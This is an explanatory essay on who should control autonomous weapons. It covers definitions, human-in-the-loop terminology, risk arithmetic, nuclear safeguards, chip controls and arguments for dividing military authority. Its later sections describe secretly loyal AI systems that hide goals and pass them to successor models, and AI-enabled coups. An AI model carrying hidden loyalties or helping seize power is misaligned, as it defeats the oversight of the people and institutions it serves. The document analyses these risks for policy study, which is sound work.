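# Centralised and decentralised control of military AI, and the risks of widely distributed autonomous weapons

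## What it means to control an autonomous weapon

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes programs that sort surveillance pictures, drones that navigate without a satellite signal, and weapons that select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Governments, officers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about who should hold these autonomous weapons. Some would leave them with a few state commands under strong safeguards, while others would let many states, companies and private owners have them. In this dispute, "control" refers to several different powers over a weapon, which different people can hold at the same time.

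### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and it compares them with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of one type of armoured vehicle. If the two match, the weapon strikes. The person who switched it on therefore doesn't know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

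This definition doesn't require AI. A landmine fits it, and the ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship also fit, as do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until a target appears. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) notes that the US Department of Defense uses almost the same wording. The category is therefore older and broader than the current attention to AI suggests. Armies mostly use these weapons in fairly limited ways, typically against missiles, radars and warships. According to the ICRC, in almost every case a human operator watches in real time and can intervene.

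A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot picks the target and fires, even if the pilot is hundreds of kilometres away and software may be keeping the aircraft steady. AI that only recommends targets also falls outside it, because a person still decides whether to attack. This second boundary is less clear in practice. People tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which is known as automation bias, and an officer who approves every item on a machine's list without looking hard at any of them adds very little to the decision.

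Two drones used in the war in Ukraine appear to differ in whether a person selects the target. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described a new interceptor that carries out most of its pursuit of an incoming drone automatically, but its operator selects the target and gives the command to engage. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that human operators steered it towards the station and that software on board then chose the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. This account rests on recovered wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed any of it. If the account is right, the Russian drone was an autonomous weapon for the last part of its flight, while the Ukrainian interceptor is not one, even though its software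 may well be more sophisticated.

States have come close to the same definition in their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the treaty's expert group, covers any weapon, or any set of weapons and equipment working as one unit, that can find, pick out and attack a target without a human operator taking part in those steps. It adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of the target. Without that addition, an army could exempt any weapon by entering a type of target, such as tanks, before launch. The CCW talks will now run for two more years without a decision on binding rules, A News reports.

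### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often classify weapons by the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, gives the usual meanings. A human in the loop has sole authority to decide when to use the weapon. A human on the loop can call the weapon in or call it off. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon completes the cycle alone.

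These labels are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, and they are hard to apply to real weapons. One example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that Western fighter pilots have fired for decades. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and steers into it. *Principles into Practice*, a work on the ethics of military AI, points out that the human is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but out of it if it means guidance to the target.

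A sentry gun is similarly hard to classify. Its commander turns it on, it shoots at anything that moves in its sector, and the commander can turn it off. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, argues that the gun is still out of the loop despite the off switch, since it selects and engages targets by itself, and that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree. Some weapons can also switch between categories. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the military lawyer Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, whichever its operator prefers. An inspector could take such a weapon apart and still not learn which setting its owner had used.

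The loop terms describe only one person and one weapon at one moment. They leave out who owns the weapon, who wrote its software and whose orders the person follows, which is their bigger shortcoming in a dispute over who should hold these weapons.

### Four kinds of control

Control of an autonomous weapon can be divided into ownership, control of updates, authority to fire and the machine's own choice of target. In a hypothetical case where an interceptor drone guards a power station, a different party holds each kind of control.

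The electricity company owns the drone, so it can store it, sell it, scrap it, or keep it grounded when somebody wants to use it. Ownership alone doesn't give the company any say over what the drone's software treats as hostile.

The manufacturer has update control, the ability to change a weapon's software after delivery. Suppose the drone accepts only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The manufacturer can then update it to recognise a new type of attack drone, widen its target profile to include light aircraft, or stop it from launching at all. The drone would look the same to the company that owns it. Rule-makers have addressed part of this problem. The GGE on LAWS asks states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The US directive on autonomous weapons, annotated by the Washington think tank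 CNAS (2023), requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference. These measures protect against careless changes and intruders, but they help little when the manufacturer is entitled to send an update that the owner doesn't want.

The air force has authority to fire, which is the right and practical ability to order or permit an attack. Its officers watch the radar, and the company's crew launches when they give permission. Ukraine runs its private air defence roughly this way. The right and the practical ability usually go together, but a crew next to a loaded launcher may be able to fire without permission, and an air force with the legal right to give orders may have no working radio link to the crew. In The Straits Times' *Private air defence takes off in Ukraine*, a representative of one firm says of the decision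 to open fire: "We cannot do so on our own." It matters a good deal whether this means that a rule forbids the crew to fire without permission or that a technical lock prevents it.

The machine makes the remaining choice, which is the target. The crew has sent the drone into a defined area of airspace that holds five moving objects. Its software scores each one against the target profile and steers the drone into the best match, provided the score clears a threshold. "Choice" is a loose word for this because the drone doesn't deliberate, but no human picked that object out of the five.

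People still shape what an autonomous weapon attacks through decisions they make in advance. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari divides target selection into steps and asks which ones humans complete before launch. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars. Humans decide that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assemble the library of radar signatures and set how closely a signal must match. The Harpy then searches for a matching signal and dives at its source, but aborts if the radar stops transmitting. The machine does more of the selection with the SPICE-250, a guided weapon that recognises types of target from camera images, because it has to use visual features as a proxy for the facts that make something a lawful target. Limiting the area and time in which a weapon can operate reduces the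 machine's share. Paul Scharre of CNAS reads the US directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

Lawyers disagree about how far a person's authorisation to fire covers what an autonomous weapon does afterwards. In an earlier edition of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It concludes that the user must be satisfied, before switching the weapon on, that every strike it could make would be lawful. Sari replies that the law requires an attacker to check the specific target, and that there is no specific target yet when the weapon is activated. A user can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a civilian van. Sari argues that the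 machine therefore has to do part of the legal checking, and that the ICRC's view, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself doesn't claim. Sari seems to have the stronger argument about timing, but the ICRC's practical advice to keep the area small, the time short and the target profile narrow still holds, because these limits leave the machine fewer ways to be wrong.

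Now suppose the drone hits an air ambulance. The electricity company, the manufacturer, an air force officer and the software could each truthfully be said to have controlled the drone. The company bought it, the manufacturer widened its target profile a week earlier, the officer permitted the launch without seeing the helicopter, and the software matched the helicopter to that profile.

In practice, one party often has several of these powers. An army that builds its own drones and writes their software has all of them except the choice left to the machine. A private firm can also combine them. Mukhina (2026) reports in *From making interceptors to guarding sky* that Ukraine has given air-defence status to a company that makes interceptors.

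### Centralised and decentralised

Under centralised control, one or a few authorities hold the weapons and decide on their use. Under decentralised control, many independent holders can each decide to use their own weapons. Both definitions include ownership, but authority to fire matters more. A rough test is to count the parties that could start an attack without asking anyone else.

If a hundred electricity companies own interceptor drones but one air force decides when any of them may fire, the air force is the only independent controller. Control becomes decentralised once the companies can launch on their own judgement, even if no drone changes owner. A general who lets captains open fire without calling headquarters also spreads out the decision, but to a lesser degree. The general can take the permission back, so the captains are not independent controllers.

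Control over software updates can make a group of weapons less decentralised than the number of owners suggests. If a thousand owners can each decide when to fire, but their drones all run one manufacturer's software, control is decentralised on an ordinary day. But the manufacturer could ground every drone with a single update, and so could a thief with its signing key. A faulty update could ground them all by accident. This would be a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, a program or a network.

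Swarms cause the most confusion here, because engineers use "decentralised" in a different sense. An officer might pick an area, a type of target and a time limit, then launch forty drones. No drone leads the others. Each one broadcasts what it has found and how far away it is. When two are heading for the same radar, the nearer one continues and the other looks for another target. If one is shot down, the rest share out its work. Execution is decentralised, because nobody at headquarters decides which drone hits which radar. Authority is still fully centralised, because one officer started the attack and no one else could have. The CCW wording fits this reading. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, under the version governments agreed in September 2026, several weapons working together can count as a single autonomous system.

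When forty landowners each fly one remotely piloted drone, people make all the decisions, and authority is spread among the forty owners. The danger is that any one of them may be reckless, angry or mistaken, whereas the swarm is dangerous because one bad order or software fault affects all forty drones. A measure that reduces one of these risks may not reduce the other.

### The state's monopoly on force

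An idea from the German sociologist Max Weber underlies the whole dispute. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Weber knew that bandits and rebels also use force, but he argued that in a modern state others have a right to use it only as far as the state allows. A licensed private guard and the electricity company's interceptor therefore fall within the monopoly, while a drug cartel's armed drone falls outside it, however primitive the drone is.

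Each state's monopoly also ends at its border. No world government licenses states, so if every country kept its autonomous weapons in government hands, Weber's condition would hold everywhere, but the world would still have nearly two hundred independent holders. "Keep these weapons under state control" can therefore mean keeping them from private owners or limiting them to a few states, which require quite different policies. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) worry about relations between states. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they write that these weapons have cast doubt on states' ability and willingness to govern the means of violence collectively.

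Most national law starts from Weber's norm that the state holds a monopoly on legitimate force, so anyone who wants private holders to have their own authority to fire has to argue for an exception. But the norm does not settle whether states should have sole control, because Weber was describing what states claim, and a state with a complete monopoly on force can use it to murder its own citizens.

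The first of the four positions, concentrating the weapons under the state, depends on whether states can still stop them from spreading. Dividing authority within the state depends on whether safeguards hold when leaders want to remove them. Wide ownership depends on whether having more owners would deter attacks or lead to more of them. Prohibiting the most dangerous types depends on whether anyone can check that the other side has complied.

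## The case for concentrating military AI under the state

Supporters of concentrating autonomous weapons under the state need only believe that a few state commands would do less harm with these weapons than thousands of separate owners would. They can believe this without thinking that governments are kind or even especially competent.

Proponents of state control base their argument on three premises. The first is that every independent holder of military AI adds some chance of misuse or accident. A holder may be malicious, but may also leave a launcher unlocked, misread a radar screen or sell a drone to someone worse. The total risk therefore grows with the number of holders, even if new holders are no more dangerous than existing ones.

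Another premise is that safeguards need institutions. An air force can vet the people who handle a weapon, test it on a range, keep it in a guarded store and court-martial anyone who fires without orders. It can also have lawyers and engineers review a weapon before troops receive it, as US rules require. A farmer who buys one armed drone to protect a field can do little more than lock it up. A large company could hire guards and testers, but it has no military courts, and each safeguard reduces its profit.

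The remaining premise is that a few holders are easier to deter, inspect and bargain with than many. Deterrence works on a party that others can find and that has something to lose. Bargaining gets harder quickly as numbers rise, because ten holders form 45 pairs that might need an understanding, while 1,000 form 499,500. But small numbers don't guarantee a bargain. The nine states with nuclear weapons have not negotiated them away. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether a few more nuclear states would make the world more dangerous.

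### How risk grows with the number of holders

The first premise can be written as a formula. Suppose that each of n holders has a probability p of a serious misuse in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that there is no serious misuse that year is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Independent holders | Chance of at least one misuse in a year, if p = 0.1% | The same, if p = 0.01% |
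|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

These values of p are only illustrations, and a tenfold error in p matters as much as a tenfold error in the number of holders. Even with few holders, the risk accumulates over time. Ten holders with a yearly risk of 0.1% each have about a 26% chance of at least one misuse over thirty years. The formula also uses the same p for every holder. If careful governments acquire a weapon first and cartels acquire it later, the real risk rises faster than the table suggests.

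The formula counts misuses but does not account for how much damage each one does. Suppose 1,000 private owners have one armed drone each, and one army has 1,000 drones. Every holder, including the army, has a 0.1% chance of misusing its drones each year. The private owners will average one misuse a year, and if each misuse does one unit of damage, their expected harm is 1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1 unit a year. The army will average one misuse every thousand years, but if that misuse involves the whole arsenal and does 1,000 units of damage, its expected harm is also 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit a year.

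So the 63% figure does not by itself justify concentration. Supporters must also argue either that the army's yearly risk of failure is lower than a private owner's or that most of its failures would involve far less than the whole arsenal. Both claims are plausible. If the army's yearly risk is a tenth of a private owner's, concentration does better unless a central failure causes more than 10,000 times the damage of a private one. The second claim fits the typical military accident, which involves one weapon or one crew.

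Two systems of control with the same expected harm may not be equally bad. After an attack with one drone, a country can investigate, punish the owner and change its rules. If a small group uses the whole arsenal to seize power, as in an AI-enabled coup, there may be nobody left who can change the rules. A cautious person might therefore accept somewhat higher expected harm to keep every failure small. This reasoning would not apply to a weapon with which a single private owner could kill a million people, since no failure would then be small. An armed quadcopter cannot do that, although a thousand of them under one person's command might come closer.

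### When the holders share software

This arithmetic changes if the holders' weapons run the same program, because their failures are then no longer independent. In the extreme case, the only possible cause of failure is a fault in one manufacturer's software, again with a yearly probability of 0.1%, so either all 1,000 drones fail or none do. The chance of at least one failure in a year drops from 63% to 0.1%, but the average number of failures is still one a year, because the fault causes 1,000 failures when it occurs.

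A mixture is more realistic. Suppose half of each holder's 0.1% risk comes from their own mistakes and half from the shared program. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 39%. The chance that all 1,000 drones fail in the same year is one in 2,000, whereas it would be negligible if failures were independent.

A thousand failures in one afternoon would probably do more damage than a thousand spread over many years, because ambulances, hospitals and air defences can handle only so much at once. Private owners who all buy from the same supplier would often misuse drones on a small scale, and would also risk a common-cause failure as large as an army's. No commander could order all their drones to land, unless the manufacturer took on that role.

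An army with a single drone program has the same weakness. It could buy from several suppliers so that one fault can't disable or misdirect all its drones, but then it has to test several programs and protect several signing keys. Concentrating ownership doesn't reduce the risk of common-cause failure unless the owner also pays for that variety.

### The most optimistic holder decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the risk grows with the number of holders even when none of them is malicious or careless. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen conclude that this would be a mistake, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone.

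Bostrom and his co-authors model parties who each estimate the value of an action and act if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single party will wrongly approve the action about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one approves is about 50%. The calculation uses the many-holders formula, with the chance of honest misjudgement in place of the chance of misuse. They call the effect the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

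In a military version, four allied governments might all have drones that can reach the same militia camp. All four want to avoid a wider war, but three think a strike would start one. The fourth thinks a strike would prevent one, so it attacks, and its allies also face the consequences.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The parties can share their information before acting. Each can demand stronger evidence, because a party that still wants to act when all the others have declined has probably made a mistake. Or they can let one member decide for the group. In the model, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the group's bias towards action, though it does not correct that person's own errors and biases.

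Centralised control is like a rule that the tallest person in a group decides for everyone, though it is more respectable. It removes the extra risk that comes from having many deciders within a country, but makes the country depend on a single decider's judgement. It does not remove that risk among the four governments in the example because, as the same paper acknowledges, deferring to national law still leaves the country with the most optimistic view of an action free to take it.

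The main objection to the unilateralist's curse is that many people whom later generations admire acted alone against the judgement of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that other pressures towards conformity may once have been so strong that the curse did some good. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman and concludes that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms.

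That objection is weaker for weapons than for most things. The post itself accepts that particular caution is warranted in areas such as sharing weapons technology. Its heroes also mostly disclosed something, rescued someone or refused an order, and a rule against launching attacks alone need not forbid any of that. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, correctly points out that the result depends on parties who aren't fully rational, which the original paper discusses at length. Fully rational parties would allow for the possibility that they are the outlier, but an officer with forty seconds to decide about a blip on a radar screen is unlikely to do so.

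### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers an extreme case of the worry about numbers. He imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never do it, but among billions of people a few would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or from delusion, and each of them could. Hundreds of cities might be destroyed, and threats of punishment would not stop people who don't care whether they survive.

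Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting in secret, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

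Bostrom lists "vast swarms of killer drones" among technologies that might give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, rather than as an example of a weapon that could become too easy to get. In such a case only a few states, perhaps just two superpowers, have the weapons, and each is afraid to wait. Scharre described a related pressure in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A military that keeps people in its decisions may feel forced to remove them from those decisions if a rival's machines react faster, and two automated forces might then escalate a clash before anyone could stop it. Taking drones away from militias and companies would not relieve these pressures. Bostrom's remedy is a global authority able to restrain states, which goes well beyond what most supporters of state control have in mind.

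The hypothesis supports state control more strongly when a weapon is both cheap and enormously destructive. Today's small drones are cheap, but an attacker would have to kill well over a billion people with them to wipe out 15% of humanity. A country can have good reasons to ban private armed drones even if it doesn't believe they threaten civilisation.

Bostrom considers extremely effective preventive policing as a response to weapons that would let individuals destroy cities. In one example, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors their output for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The main objection is that whoever ran the system could use it to make a tyranny permanent. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would likewise be a "single point of failure", and says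 he is not weighing these dangers against the benefits. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Supporters of concentration who appeal to the vulnerable world hypothesis still have to show that their solution would be less dangerous than the weapons.

### The nuclear precedent

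Nuclear weapons are the usual example of how tight central control can work. No one has used one in war since 1945, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. The people who manage them face what Scharre, a guest on 80,000 Hours, calls the "always/never dilemma". The weapon must always fire when the legitimate authority orders it to, or an enemy might gamble on a failure, but it must never fire otherwise, whether by accident or because of a rogue officer. Most measures that help meet one of these requirements make the other harder to meet.

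The best-known device for the "never" half is the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command. Without the code, a crew that goes mad or a thief who steals the warhead can't make it explode as designed. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The United States began to fit these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons stationed in Europe. Its missile submarines went without them for decades because the navy feared that a submerged crew might not receive the code when they needed it.

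An incident from October 1962 shows the purpose of such a lock. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how US warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. The captain and the political officer could launch the submarine's nuclear torpedo if both agreed, and both did. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. If the launch had required a code kept in Moscow, the crew could not have fired the torpedo even without Arkhipov there, but they also could not have fired it if war had really begun.

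Central control still required individual judgement at the top. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he reported a malfunction because five missiles made no sense as an opening strike and ground radar showed nothing. Scharre uses the story to argue that an automated system would have done whatever it had been programmed to do.

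Autonomous drones fit this precedent badly, mainly because they are cheap. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and conspicuous plants can produce, while a small attack drone needs only motors, a battery, a camera, a processor and explosives. Inspectors can't cut off the world's supply of cameras and motors, and most people who buy them are harmless.

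Autonomous weapons are harder to secure than nuclear warheads because their most valuable part may be software, which can be copied. An owner can notice that a warhead is missing, but someone who copies a targeting program leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. A permissive action link, the code lock on a nuclear weapon, protects only the weapon it is fitted to. A skilled thief can delete the part of a targeting program that checks for a code and install the rest on different hardware.

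The "always" half of the dilemma is also harder to satisfy for drones than for nuclear weapons. A president may have several minutes to authorise a nuclear launch, but an interceptor may have only seconds to meet an incoming drone, and its radio link may be jammed. Scharre put the number of drones on Ukraine's front lines in the tens of thousands, and an army can't send each of them a fresh code before every flight. It would probably unlock whole batches at the start of a battle. The lock would then protect drones in a warehouse but do very little for those at the front, where troops are most likely to lose them.

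Some of the nuclear approach also works for autonomous weapons. Locks make sense for weapons that are large, few and slow to launch, such as a long-range autonomous missile or the launcher for a big swarm. A drone could also refuse to arm without a recent certificate from its owner's command, so that a captured one would stop working after a week. This would stop casual thieves, but not a state laboratory with time to take the drone apart. The certificate server would also become a target, because an enemy who disabled it could ground the fleet.

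### Regulating AI as a weapon

The economics blogger Noah Smith applies the same reasoning to AI in general in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026). He wrote it during a dispute between the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and the AI company Anthropic, which objected to uses such as autonomous drone swarms and mass surveillance. The department stopped working with Anthropic, turned to its competitor OpenAI and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

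Smith dislikes how the government behaved but thinks it has to win the underlying argument over who controls AI. He starts from the state's monopoly on force, which the state would lose once a private army could defeat it. American law already protects that monopoly by restricting more powerful weapons more tightly. A private citizen may own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. AI company leaders expect their systems to become as powerful as nuclear weapons. If they are right, Smith argues, a company that insists on full control over its AI is asking to own a private nuclear arsenal, which no government will allow for long.

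He then asks why the public can have AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, with no licence and no monitoring. Agents could soon let an angry teenager order a dangerous virus or attack the software that runs cars and industrial robots. Smith himself raises the best counter-example, cars. A driver can kill a crowd, but governments still let almost everyone own a car because the economy depends on them. Smith suspects the real reason governments left agents alone was that nobody had yet used one for an atrocity, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

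Noahpinion also quotes two writers who disagree about the Anthropic case. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues that the company shouldn't decide how the military uses its capabilities, because voters elect the president but not a chief executive. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, agrees that such contract terms may be unwise. But he says that the government could have cancelled the contract, and that threatening to ruin a company over its terms is an attack on private property. His objection shows that a government can claim a monopoly on force and then use that claim to punish a supplier for saying no, though it doesn't show that companies should control weapons.

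Smith's scale of gun, tank and bomb is useful for drones, but a drone's place on it depends on how many one person can launch together. One small autonomous drone is closer to the gun, while a thousand launched together are closer to the tank, or worse, although each drone is legally the same object. Licensing rules that use Smith's scale would therefore have to be based on how many weapons a person can command at once and how much each can destroy. Drones, like cars, also have civilian uses. Those used by farmers, surveyors and film crews differ from weapons mainly in what they carry and what software they run, so a strict ban on the hardware would be expensive and a ban on the software would be hard to enforce.

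### Non-proliferation without a monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer the most detailed plan for keeping dangerous AI away from small groups. They argue that great powers can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. Under the plan, great powers would also limit what terrorists and small rogue states can do, because those groups are less predictable.

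Under the plan, governments would first control the advanced chips needed to develop the most capable AI systems, treating them like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips are still at their recorded locations. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch off in the wrong country. They might need regular cryptographic permission to keep running, similar to the permissive action links that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The plan would also protect trained models from theft and have AI companies screen their customers and block dangerous requests.

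The three authors don't expect the chip locks to be perfect, and they think it's implausible to keep secrets from a superpower's spies without crippling the companies involved. They aim to stop well-funded terrorists and give societies time to become more resilient.

They argue for restricting access on the basis of the offence–defence balance. They would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it helps attackers and the damage could be catastrophic. As evidence for the second category, they cite engineered diseases, which spread before anyone has a cure, and attacks on power and water systems, which often run software that nobody has updated for years. Neither example is strong evidence about drones, because interceptors may prove cheap enough to favour the defender in some places, and small drones don't copy themselves as viruses do.

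Chip controls would also do little to stop the spread of simple autonomous weapons. A drone that only has to recognise a truck can run a small program on a processor much less powerful than the chips the plan would track. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend domestic drone manufacturing, and suggest that superpowers compete in that instead of each trying to be the only one with capable AI.

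They also reject the most extreme form of concentration, a single government project that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI. Rivals would see its buildings in satellite images and would not wait for it to succeed. They might sabotage or bomb it, or rush their own work and take more risks. The proposed alternative is a "Multipolar Strategy", in which several great powers keep advanced AI and cooperate to deny it to everyone smaller. That would keep the number of holders low, but each would still have to be trusted with its own arsenal.

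## The case for dividing authority within the state

Some people accept that only states should hold autonomous weapons but don't trust any single person inside the state to command them all. They would divide the authority to fire, and control of the weapons' software, among enough officials and institutions that no president, general or contractor could use the weapons to take over the country. They also see a company secretly building its own army as a danger, and they want several government bodies to oversee any work on weapons.

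Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed case for dividing authority within the state, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They write about future AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots capable of fully replacing soldiers. They stress that the AI of 2025 was far from this, but thought such AI might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

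### Why a ruler needs soldiers

To stage a coup, a would-be dictator needs other people to drive trucks, guard the television station and, if necessary, shoot. Any of them can refuse, warn somebody or fail to turn up. Forethought argues that this need for cooperation spreads power through a society, even under a dictatorship. Established democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer invited into a plot will usually expect it to fail. A plotter with fully autonomous weapons would not need to persuade anyone to take part.

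Two failed coups show how soldiers have helped stop a seizure of power by refusing orders. In April 1961 four retired French generals tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Foreign Legion paratroopers seized the main buildings in Algiers overnight, and for a day or two the plotters seemed to have won. But many of the soldiers in Algeria were conscripts with transistor radios, and on the Sunday evening they heard de Gaulle forbid every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Many units stayed in their barracks, and pilots flew transport planes to mainland France so that the plotters couldn't use them. The coup collapsed within five days.

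In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd around it. The plotters planned an assault led by Alpha, an elite KGB unit, but its officers refused to go, and several army commanders stalled. Accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order to attack, and some come from officers who had good reason to say afterwards that they had refused.

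If autonomous vehicles had replaced the conscripts in Algeria and obeyed whichever general held the local command codes, de Gaulle's broadcast would have made no difference. If they had obeyed only the government in Paris, the plot would probably have failed on the first night, sooner than it did with human soldiers, but de Gaulle would also have had an army that could never refuse his orders.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, though. Human soldiers carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, by Forethought's own count. Refusal also does little when only one person disobeys. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and court-martialled him, and the troops went in without him. But the possibility of refusal still makes a coup riskier to attempt, because the plotters can't know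 in advance how many people will disobey.

Current drones don't remove this uncertainty, because technicians have to charge them, arm them and carry them to the launch site, and any technician can refuse. But a plotter who needs fifty technicians can choose them much more carefully than one who needs five thousand infantry. The check therefore weakens gradually as each person commands more weapons, well before armed forces are fully automated.

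### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

AI systems have singular loyalty if they obey one person or a small group, whatever the law says. This loyalty can be open. Forethought imagines a head of state who correctly points out that the constitution makes him commander-in-chief, and asks for robots that follow his orders. A rival power is arming, so the military is in a hurry. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

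A secretly loyal system appears to serve the army or the government while it works for somebody else. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. In 2025 such deception was crude, easy to detect and took a lot of technical work, so an engineer would have struggled to build it into a major model unnoticed. Forethought worries that once AI does most AI research, a chief executive could tell one generation of systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next. Each generation would pass it on until a military bought weapons descended from these systems, perhaps years after the original tampering.

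Even if nobody tampers with the army's weapons during development, a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything their opponents can use. They could demand this exclusivity on security grounds and keep the AI's abilities secret.

A head of state could stage a coup using AI systems loyal to him alone. In one scenario, the military replaces some of its soldiers with autonomous forces during a crisis, when objections are easier to dismiss. The head of state gets a command system that gives his orders too much weight, and AI advisers help him draft a justification that presents an illegal order as a lawful emergency measure. Part of the force then occupies the parliament and the main ministries while the rest stays where it is. He doesn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few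 battalions when nobody else intervened. Strikes and civil disobedience may then achieve little if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and he could eventually replace his own supporters too.

The other military routes in the Forethought report end in much the same way but start with different people. A developer could activate a secret loyalty. Someone with exclusive hacking tools could take over weapons that the army had deployed in good faith, most easily if the weapons all shared the same flaw. Or the owner of automated factories could build a new force so quickly, and with so few human workers, that nobody raised the alarm. This last route works even if the official army has no autonomous weapons.

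The argument depends heavily on machines that can do everything a soldier does, and on one group getting well ahead of everyone else. If several companies and governments stay roughly level, they can check each other's systems, which makes the secret routes much harder. But the route through open loyalty needs only a leader with a good excuse and an army that has automated enough of its work.

### Rules, suppliers and oversight

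Forethought starts with rules for the legitimate use of AI, under which military systems should obey the law and no one person should be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. One way to limit individual control is to keep the ordinary chain of command. Each junior officer would control a small group of weapons, so a general who wanted to use a thousand of them would have to act through many human subordinates. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together only after several people approve the order, possibly with a court able to veto it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, so that only human troops could put down an insurrection.

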